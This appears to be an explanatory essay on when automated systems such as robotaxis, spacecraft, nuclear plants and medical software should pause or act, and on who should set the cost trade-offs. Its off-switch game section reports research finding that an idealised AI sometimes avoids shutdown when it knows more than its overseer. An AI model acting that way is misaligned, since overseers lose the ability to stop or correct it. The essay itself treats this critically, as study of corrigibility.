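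### What followed NHTSA's letter

NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the letter was not a binding rule, named no company and set no performance standard. But the agency warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns.

According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, Waymo was clearly the main target. It declined to comment, but in the individual cases it had stressed its training for first responders and its willingness to learn. Axios noted that NHTSA often opens safety investigations into similar concerns but had not done so here, and that it was loosening other rules for driverless vehicles at the same time.

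The agency also asked for comments on its updated framework for automated vehicles. NACTO, an association of more than 100 North American cities and transit agencies, replied in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) that responders still could not move the vehicles quickly from emergency scenes. It asked NHTSA to cover this in its guidance and to set out what the agency expects of remote assistance.

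The most concrete changes came in November, when Waymo filed two recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one recall improves how the cars respond when police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo finished that update on 6 November. The update followed a collision, and the report does not connect it with the July meetings.

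The other recall covers closed freeway lanes. When Waymo filed it, the company was still working on a lasting remedy and had stopped using freeways nationwide. In July, Transport Topics (2026) reported that Waymo had issued an earlier recall and suspended freeway driving after cars drove through construction zones at speed. The October and November incidents show that the problem continued after that first response.

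### When a car moves off too soon

Regulators and cities want driverless cars to get out of the way, but a car that is too ready to move can drive off when staying stopped would protect someone. Waymo's cars have made this mistake beside school buses.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this behaviour.

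Waymo changed its software in November 2025 so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. Claims Journal reports that a year later NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it was deployed. At least one of these violations, the January incident in Austin, had a different immediate cause, a remote agent's wrong answer.

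In the collision that led to the recall over hand signals, the car also failed to stay stopped. It had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. If the software treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of view, it made an error like the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept discarding the pedestrian's past positions. A car told to stop should stay stopped until someone withdraws the order or the car has good evidence that it no longer applies.

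#### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The most serious case of leaving a stop too soon happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. Cruise, then a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It was then in a stable stopped condition, and staying there would have let rescuers reach her.

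The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane by pulling over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) towards the kerb, reaching 7.7 mph, and seriously injured her. It stopped again because the software detected a fault in the car's motion, not because it detected a person underneath.

A side camera captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software never identified them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

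Pulling over is usually better after a minor bump because it takes the car out of traffic and clears the road for others. In this case it was dangerous because the software did not know where the person was. Under the earlier assumptions for a city street, waiting ten minutes in the lane carries about a 0.5% risk of another crash. Even a 2% chance that someone is under the car or touching it would outweigh that risk, because moving could immediately injure or kill them.

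California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind. The corrected response still depends on the software recognising the type of collision.

### The NEAR spacecraft's aborted burn

Most spacecraft similarly default to a safe mode when they detect a serious fault. They stop their planned activities, turn their solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions. This works well in open space, where a spacecraft can coast for days without hitting anything. But during an engine burn that has to happen at a particular time, waiting can cause the spacecraft to miss its target.

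On 20 December 1998, NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft began the largest of several burns that were to bring it into orbit around the asteroid Eros. The review board that investigated the failure published its findings in November 1999. It described this sequence:

1. The main engine ignited, and its normal start-up jolt pushed the spacecraft sideways.
2. The sideways acceleration crossed a safety limit that engineers had set too low, so the software aborted the burn almost immediately.
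3. The list of commands for an aborted burn lacked one that it needed, and the spacecraft began to turn out of control.
4. Within a minute or so, controllers lost contact, and they did not regain it for 27 hours.
5. The spacecraft fired its thrusters thousands of times before it settled in its most basic safe mode.

NEAR used 29 kilograms of fuel, enough to change its speed by about 96 metres per second. It flew past Eros on 23 December instead of slowing to meet it. A replacement burn on 3 January 1999 succeeded, but the spacecraft did not enter orbit until February 2000, about 13 months late. It still had enough fuel for the planned mission, with almost none to spare.

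The abort was unnecessary because the engine was working normally. The missing command then made the consequences much worse. If the abort had worked properly, NEAR would still have missed the burn, but it would have kept most of the fuel, and controllers would have had an extra day to plan another attempt. Engineers need to test the transition to a safe state as thoroughly as the manoeuvre it interrupts, because the machine will make that transition at a bad time.

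#### Manoeuvres that must not be interrupted

Some missions change their fault responses for the hours when a stop would do the most damage. In 2004, the Cassini spacecraft had to fire its engine for about 96 minutes so that Saturn's gravity would capture it. A radio signal from Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth, so nobody could restart the burn in time. If the main engine failed, Cassini's software was programmed to switch to the spare and continue the burn.

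The New Horizons spacecraft handled faults differently before and during its Pluto flyby. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its closest approach, a fault put it into safe mode, and controllers had time to restore it. For the flyby itself, engineers programmed it to try to correct a fault on its own and rejoin its timetable, because it would have passed Pluto before a reply could arrive from Earth.

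Spacecraft with these settings still respond to some faults. An engine that pushes in the wrong direction, for example, can do more harm than no burn at all. Designers have to decide beforehand which faults are worse than a missed manoeuvre, and let the spacecraft continue through the rest. They also limit the exception to a short period, after which the spacecraft goes back to waiting by default.

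The cars in Austin and Dallas were partway through a much smaller manoeuvre of this kind. If a car becomes unsure halfway through a three-point turn and its sensors show the space is clear, it could finish slowly and stop beside the kerb. A car that might not be able to finish shouldn't begin the turn where emergency vehicles are likely to need the road.

### A test for any stop

When judging whether a machine should stop, and whether it should stay stopped, it helps to ask what harm can arise while the machine is stationary, how fast that harm grows, and who can end the stop and how soon. The table gives the answers for six situations.

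| Situation | Harm that can arise | How fast it grows | Who can end the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a parking bay | Almost none | Hardly at all | The car or its operator, at any time |
| Car in a motorway lane at night | Another vehicle hits it | With every vehicle that approaches | The car, if it can still drive; otherwise police or a tow truck |
| Car across a street near a fire | Crews arrive late | By the minute, once they need the road | The car, a remote assistant or a responder with access to the controls |
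| Car with a person underneath | Treatment comes late | By the minute, but moving can injure the person at once | Rescuers who can lift the car |
| Spacecraft coasting between planets | Lost observations | Over days or weeks | Controllers on Earth |
| Spacecraft starting its arrival burn | It misses its target | Often within minutes | Only its own software |

The answers combine into a simple comparison. If harm accumulates at a steady rate r, the stop will last for a time D, and moving carries an expected harm m, then stopping is the better choice when

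r × D < m.

In the motorway example, r was 0.09 crashes an hour and m was 0.001, which gave the limit of 40 seconds. After the Cruise crash, m was very large, so the car should have stayed where it was even if help had been slow to arrive. At the start of NEAR's burn, the engine was healthy and m was small, while the chance to slow down for Eros was disappearing.

D is often the hardest of these to estimate. The Dallas deputy waited minutes for an assistant, though a designer may assume an answer within seconds. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow-truck operators spent hours removing Waymo cars after the San Francisco power cut. The estimate should therefore be based on how long help takes on a bad day.

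The answers can also change after the car has stopped. A car waiting on an empty street does no harm until an emergency vehicle approaches, and then r rises sharply. The car therefore has to keep comparing the two choices while it waits, with its sensors on and a way out open. If it can no longer move on its own, a responder needs to be able to release it without first giving a badge number.

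## How designers set the limit between waiting and acting

Designers can decide in advance when a machine should act at once and when it should wait to find out more. They need to estimate how likely a detected hazard is to be real, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how much a delay would weaken the response.

### A simple rule for waiting

The rule uses five quantities:

- p, the chance that the hazard is real
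- M, the cost of a missed action
- F, the cost of a needless action
- e, the share of the harm that acting now would avert
- e′, the share that the same action would avert after the delay

If the machine acts now, a real hazard still does some of its harm, and a false one leads to a needless action. The expected cost is

pM(1 − e) + (1 − p)F.

If the machine waits and the delay removes all doubt, it never acts needlessly, but it responds late to a real hazard. The expected cost is then pM(1 − e′). Waiting is cheaper only when

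(1 − p)F > pM(e − e′).

The left side is the saving from avoiding needless actions, and the right side is the extra harm from responding late.

Suppose p = 0.2, M = 100 and F = 1, so the left side is 0.8. If the delay cuts e from 0.9 to 0.1, the right side is 0.2 × 100 × 0.8 = 16, and the machine should act. If the delay lowers e by only 0.01, the right side is 0.2, and the machine should wait. The two sides are equal when e falls by 0.04.

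The length of the delay matters only through its effect on e. A one-second delay makes almost no difference in an aircraft high above the ground, but in Tempe it took up nearly all the time in which braking could still have helped.

The more often alarms are false, the stronger the case for waiting. When only one alarm in 1,001 is real, as in the earlier example of a car's detector, a machine with M = 100 and F = 1 should wait even if the delay makes its response useless. With M = 10,000, it should wait only if the delay lowers e by less than 0.1. A designer who gets the first result has good reason to improve the detector before connecting it to the brakes.

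Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, call the loss from responding late the "expected cost of delayed action". They apply the idea to moving injured people to hospital, and describe its earlier use at NASA for problems with the Space Shuttle's engines. They distinguish urgency, where the loss grows steadily with delay, from a deadline, before which delay causes little or no loss. The deadline is often uncertain.

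When a deadline is uncertain, its average can be misleading. The car in the first example, travelling at 20 m/s, could pause for one second and still stop in time if it detected the van at 60 metres, but not at 50. If it detects the van at 60 metres nine times in ten and at 50 metres otherwise, the average distance is 59 metres, from which it could pause and still stop in time. But the pause would cause a collision one time in ten.

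### When the delay leaves some doubt

Few checks remove all doubt. Suppose a check confirms a share s of real hazards and wrongly confirms a share f of false ones, and the machine acts only on a confirmation. Waiting is then cheaper than acting now when

(1 − p)(1 − f)F > pM(e − s·e′).

Suppose p, M and F are as before, but the check confirms 95% of real hazards and clears 90% of false ones, and the delay lowers e only from 0.9 to 0.89. The left side is then 0.72 and the right side 1.09, so the machine should act at once, although a perfect check would justify the same delay.

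The reason is that even a reassuring result leaves too much risk. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the hazard is real falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4%.

Acting is better than doing nothing whenever p is above F/(F + Me′), which is about 1.1% here. The machine should therefore act whatever the check finds, so there is no reason to wait for it. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) gives the general result that a test has no value if the same action is best after every possible outcome, and a negative value if running the test uses any time or resources.

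Doctors use the same reasoning when they decide whether to test for tuberculosis. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* advises them to treat without a further test if a negative result would still leave the disease likely enough to treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits Pauker and Kassirer with the idea that an imperfect test splits one threshold into two. A doctor should do nothing when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test when it is between the two, and treat at once when it is above the upper one.

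For a machine, delay narrows the range in which checking makes sense. The table uses the same imperfect check, with M = 100, F = 1 and e = 0.9.

| Share of harm averted after the check (e′) | Do nothing if p is below | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.12% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.21% | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.04% | 1.11% |

In the last row, the range has almost vanished. The check is as accurate as before, but its result comes too late to help much.

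Designers also must decide what the machine does if it is still unsure when the delay ends. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) studies cars that receive hazard reports from other vehicles and can postpone a decision until more reports arrive. Cars that stayed unsure and did nothing missed more hazards than cars that had to decide at once. Cars that waited and then followed their best guess made fewer errors of both kinds. The paper therefore treats uncertainty as a state in which the car waits and then decides by a set rule.

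Machines can usually put off a decision more than once. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) models repeated waiting in missions such as a drone flight. After each imperfect signal about the drone's condition, the software either aborts the mission or continues until the next signal. While the drone is climbing, each wait lengthens the descent it would need after an abort.

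Applying the simple rule at every reading can lead to two errors. If each wait lowers e by 0.01 and the software always predicts that the next reading will settle the matter, every wait looks worthwhile, but after five waits e has fallen by more than the allowable 0.04. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* identifies the opposite error, in which several tests would be valuable together but none seems worthwhile alone. Designers can avoid both errors by comparing whole sequences of waits, as ACAS X does for aircraft, or at least by limiting the total delay.

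### When the chance of a real hazard is poorly known

Designers may not need a precise value of p. Rearranged, the simple rule favours waiting only when p is below

F / (F + M(e − e′)).

With M = 100 and F = 1, this limit is 1.2% if the delay lowers e by 0.8, and 50% if it lowers e by 0.01. A designer who knows only that p is between 5% and 40% can still choose correctly by acting in the first case and waiting in the second.

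The uncertainty about p matters when the limit falls inside the range of plausible values, as it does when the delay lowers e by 0.04 and the limit is 20%. Because expected cost changes in proportion to p, a designer can compare the average of the plausible values with the limit. If 5% and 40% are equally likely, the average is 22.5%, so the machine should act. A designer who wants to avoid the worst mistake would also have it act, since waiting when p is 40% adds 1.0 to the expected cost, while acting when p is 5% adds 0.75.

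Averages are less suitable when the machine can detect the conditions that make p vary. If most alarms are false near overhead signs and most are real near schools, a single limit will produce too many needless actions near the signs and too many missed actions near the schools.

### When a partial response is possible

A machine can also respond lightly while it checks whether a hazard is real. Suppose light braking costs 0.1 if the hazard is false, compared with 1 for hard braking. If the hazard is real, light braking would leave the car enough time and distance to avert 60% of the harm, compared with 90% for braking hard now and 10% for waiting without braking. The table gives the expected costs with M = 100, assuming the check removes all doubt.

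| Response | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without braking | **0.09** | 1.80 | 18.0 |
| Brake lightly while checking | 0.14 | **0.90** | 8.1 |
| Brake hard now | 1.01 | 1.18 | **2.8** |

Waiting, light braking and hard braking each work best at a different level of risk, so a system that can only wait or brake hard will handle moderately doubtful alarms badly. Light braking is a poor substitute for hard braking when the hazard is probably real, yet Uber's rule after the pause called for a gradual slowdown when the system rated a crash most likely.

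### Asking a person: the off-switch game

A machine may also be unsure whether a person wants it to act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

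Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want and chooses rationally will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative. If U is the action's value to the person, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of

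E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0).

The advantage of waiting is the smaller of two amounts, the expected benefit of a good action and the expected harm of a bad one. Here these are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. A robot that is certain about the action's value gains nothing by waiting, because it would learn nothing new from the person's answer.

#### A cost of delay

In this model, waiting carries no penalty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a penalty for communicating with the person. The robot should then defer only if the benefit is at least as large as the penalty, so in the example it should defer only if the penalty is 4 or less. A robot with no uncertainty never defers if asking carries any penalty, even when the person is perfectly rational.

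Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect choices. The robot never deferred when its software produced a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the robot for communicating. In an emergency, however, nobody can remove the penalty, because the distance to the hazard shrinks while the robot communicates.

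#### Human error

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and consider it irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices closely follow the action's value. The second term is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot at random. Similarly, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less reason to let the person switch it off when it is very certain and knows the person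 is irrational.

Delay reduces how much human error the robot can tolerate, so a reviewer who is accurate enough for slow decisions may be too unreliable for urgent ones. In the example, suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting immediately if ε is below 40%. If the delay also halves the value of a good action, waiting is worth 3 − 7ε, which is better only if ε is below about 14%.

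A person may also know less about the situation than the AI system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the two have different information, a system following the best policy sometimes avoids shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. The result applies to an idealised system that shares the person's goals. A real system may misjudge the situation or have the wrong goals, so the result is a poor reason to remove its off switch.

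The original game leaves out designs like the F-16's ground-collision system, which acts without asking but lets the pilot interrupt.

### Time limits for nuclear plants

A plant operator cannot work through these calculations while dozens of alarms are sounding. Some industries therefore decide in advance how much time a person must have, and require automatic action when less is available.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains how the regulator applies a 30-minute rule. For faults that develop in less time than that, safety systems should start automatically and need no human help. The plant's safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, should not depend on operators doing anything for about 30 minutes after the plant alerts them. Operators may still act sooner, including by starting a safety system, but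 they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly to a continuing fault.

Suppose a fault occurs and the plant alerts its operators one minute later. They need 19 minutes to diagnose it and 6 to carry out the response, so they would probably finish at minute 26. Under the rule, however, the designer cannot count on them to begin the response before minute 31 or finish it before minute 37. If the safety system must start by minute 45, the designer can rely on the operators to start it. If it must start by minute 35, it has to be automatic, even though the operators would probably have started it in time.

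The 30-minute rule rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and do not yet understand what is happening. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Thirty minutes is the minimum, so if diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the designer must allow 40.

Other bodies set the limit slightly differently. ONR says that the association of western European nuclear regulators counts the 30 minutes from the event instead of from the alert. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

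Exceptions are possible when the task is simple. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, has few faults to recognise and always responds by stopping the crane. A driver using partial automation is also in control, at least in theory, but must choose between braking, steering and doing nothing, and may not be watching.

#### The American standard

In the United States, by contrast, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) set minimum times that a design had to allow for operators to act before its safety analysis could rely on them. If the plant could not provide that time, the action had to be automatic. The standard covered events in which the reactor had already shut down automatically, so operators were not relied on for the shutdown, the most urgent step.

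There was little evidence for these times at first, and the draft criteria included an acknowledgement that adequate data were lacking, according to an early document in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) archive. In later simulator tests, 24 groups of operators from three power companies worked through ten exercises, and the NRC archive shows that their response times generally fell within the draft limits. This is encouraging, but operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

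In 1995, NRC staff proposed adopting the 1994 standard to settle a long-running question about when operator actions should be automatic. The agency's advisory committee objected because, according to the NRC, the technical basis for the standard was not available for review. The agency closed the question in 2000 without any new requirement, according to NRC's *Item B-17*. NRC staff concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and safety studies of each plant had dealt with the concern.

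The NRC had earlier estimated the costs and benefits of more automation. It assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. Automation would have cost about $72 million across 143 plants and avoided 7,800 person-rem of radiation exposure (the sum of the doses to everyone affected), or about $9,200 per person-rem. The NRC warned that a more detailed analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction, so the estimate was too uncertain to show whether more automation was worth its cost.

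In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the NRC alerted plant owners to a recent increase in changes that replaced automatic actions with human ones. The American Nuclear Society has since revised its standard, and the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time that manual actions need.

### Time limits in chemical plants and cars

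Chemical engineers use process safety time, the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if no safety function responded. Because this time varies from plant to plant, IEC 61511, the main international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, does not set a single figure.

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling at 120°C, heats up by 3°C a minute and becomes dangerous at 180°C. The process safety time is 20 minutes. An alarm sounds at 150°C, after 10 minutes, and emergency cooling takes 4 minutes to work once started. The operator therefore has 6 minutes to notice, diagnose and act. If the company can rely on its operators only when they have at least 10 minutes, emergency cooling must start automatically. Moving the alarm to 135°C would give the operator 11 minutes but would also produce more false alarms.

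Car designers usually have much less time. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses a fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. The car must detect the fault and react to it within that interval. If it cannot reach a safe state that quickly, it can enter a temporary emergency mode that keeps the risk acceptable until it does.

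Suppose a faulty steering motor could push a car out of its lane in half a second. The shortest average time in the takeover experiments was 0.69 seconds, so the design cannot rely on the driver. If the electronics take 0.1 seconds to detect the fault and 0.2 seconds to cut the motor's power, an automatic response takes 0.3 seconds, which is within the half-second limit.

| Rule | When the clock starts | When the response must be automatic |
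|---|---|---|
| ONR's 30-minute rule | When the plant alerts the operator | When safety would depend on an operator acting within about 30 minutes |
| Process safety time | When the process or its controls fail | When an operator cannot reliably respond in the time left after detection and plant response |
| Fault-tolerant time interval | When the fault occurs | When a driver cannot reliably control the fault before the hazardous event |

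ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but during Uber's pause the software withheld braking as its designers intended. A company that checked only its fault-tolerant time intervals could therefore approve a dangerous pause. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but have an inadequate design or inadequate sensors.

### Computation is also delay

A machine delays action while it calculates. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, an experimental medical program that decided when to stop calculating. In one test, it had to determine whether a patient had a minor reaction or a life-threatening breathing problem that required dangerous treatment. As it calculated, it narrowed the range of possible values for the probability of the serious illness. Meanwhile, the value of treating that illness fell,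 so the probability needed to justify treatment rose.

The program Protos repeatedly compared the likely benefit of more calculation with the harm from delay, including the delay caused by the comparison itself. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the dangerous treatment. A complete calculation later gave the same answer. When Horvitz and Rutledge made the case less urgent, the program continued for 40 seconds.

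Modern language models have a similar trade-off between the quality of an answer and how long the user waits for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have improved these models by letting them use more computation before giving a final answer, with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

#### The MortalMATH study

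In *MortalMATH*, Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would put an emergency before a maths problem. They combined 10 algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's situation to make 150 prompts. The situations had five levels of urgency, from a noisy airport to a failed parachute or a cobra bite. Each description ended with the user changing the subject and asking for help with an assignment.

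At the highest levels of urgency, Llama 3.1 8B declined to solve the problem in almost 80% of cases and usually directed the user to get help. Qwen3 32B and GPT-4.1 nano almost never declined, and they solved more than 90% of the problems correctly even when the user described dying. The models that reasoned at length often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer. An instruction to put the user's safety above all else helped Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but had little effect on the strongest reasoning models.

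Lanzeray and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it lacked a final answer in a special box. A model that first told the user to call an ambulance and then solved the problem therefore counted as not refusing. Some of the descriptions were medically doubtful, such as one that treated the smell of burnt toast as a sign of a stroke. The study mostly covered small models, well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so it does not show how current systems behave.

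Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training models to find correct answers makes them ignore emergencies, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. GPT-4.1 nano is a weak example for their case because it does not reason at length before answering.

The waiting rule also suggests that the delay was the smaller problem. A snakebite victim who needs an ambulance loses little from a 15-second wait, but may lose a great deal if the answer contains only algebra. Someone in freefall is unlikely to be saved by anything a chatbot writes. An unnecessary sentence of advice does the user almost no harm, so F is tiny and the model should give the warning before it works on the problem. For a model that controls a vehicle or medical device, however, 15 seconds could be longer than the time available to act.

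### What to measure before approving a pause

A company that wants to build in a pause should be able to supply evidence on these points:

- **How many alarms are real.** The company needs recorded alarms from the roads, speeds and weather in which the system will operate. A figure from daytime tests may be badly wrong at night.
- **What the pause finds out.** Replaying recorded alarms can establish how many false ones disappear during the pause and how many real ones the system wrongly dismisses.
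- **How much protection the pause costs.** Tests should measure the harm averted with and without it, including reductions in impact speed, across the full range of detection distances.
- **How long the whole response takes.** This includes computation, communication, queues and the slowest human responses.
- **What needless action does.** The company should count injuries inside the vehicle and crashes with following traffic, as well as complaints.
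- **What happens when the pause ends.** The system needs a tested response for a confirmed hazard, a dismissed one and one that is still in doubt.

*Dual Stress* (2026) offers a useful test for protection lost to the pause. It divides the braking a vehicle needs by the most braking it can deliver. Once the result exceeds 1, braking alone can no longer prevent contact. An alarm counts as usable only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before that moment, and a further test checks whether braking at the alarm prevents the collision. A company could run the same tests on the moment the vehicle's pause ends instead of the alarm. It should also count how often braking too late to prevent a crash would still make it less severe.

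ONR advises inspectors to check whether a small, foreseeable delay could cause a sudden loss of safety, which it calls a "cliff edge". In the van example, the cliff edge lies between detection distances of 50 and 60 metres. The company should therefore vary its assumptions and measure the result each time, especially if the pause passes only narrowly.

### Who should choose the costs

Engineers can measure most of these quantities, but M and F also depend on how people value different harms. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* leaves that valuation to whoever applies its method. Horvitz and Rutledge base it on the preferences of the person at risk. They would ask what chance of instant, painless death that person would accept to be rid of the emergency if treatment came now, and what chance if it came later. The difference measures the harm of the delay in micromorts, or one-in-a-million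 chances of death. In practice, an expert made the judgments, and Rutledge supplied the knowledge of emergency medicine.

This works for a patient deciding about their own treatment, but a pedestrian never agrees to a car's settings. The company and its passengers notice most of the needless braking, while many of the missed actions harm people outside the car. A company that gives too much weight to passenger comfort will set F too high or M too low. If it uses M = 100 when the people at risk would choose 1,000, it will accept ten times as much loss of protection from a pause as they would. Needless braking also harms following drivers, who are bystanders too, so M should not simply be as large as possible.

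A public regulator is better placed to set the ratio of M to F, because it answers to everyone on the road. It could decide how many needless hard stops are worth accepting to prevent one death. Regulators already decide part of this indirectly when they set braking tests and limits on false activation. Companies would still estimate p, e and e′ because they know more about their own systems, but the regulator should be able to check their data.

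A single national ratio would be crude, and a regulator could take years to revise it. Companies could be allowed to use a more cautious value in some places, such as near schools, as long as they published it. In Tempe, the people crossing North Mill Avenue could not have known that the cars passing them would wait a second before braking hard.
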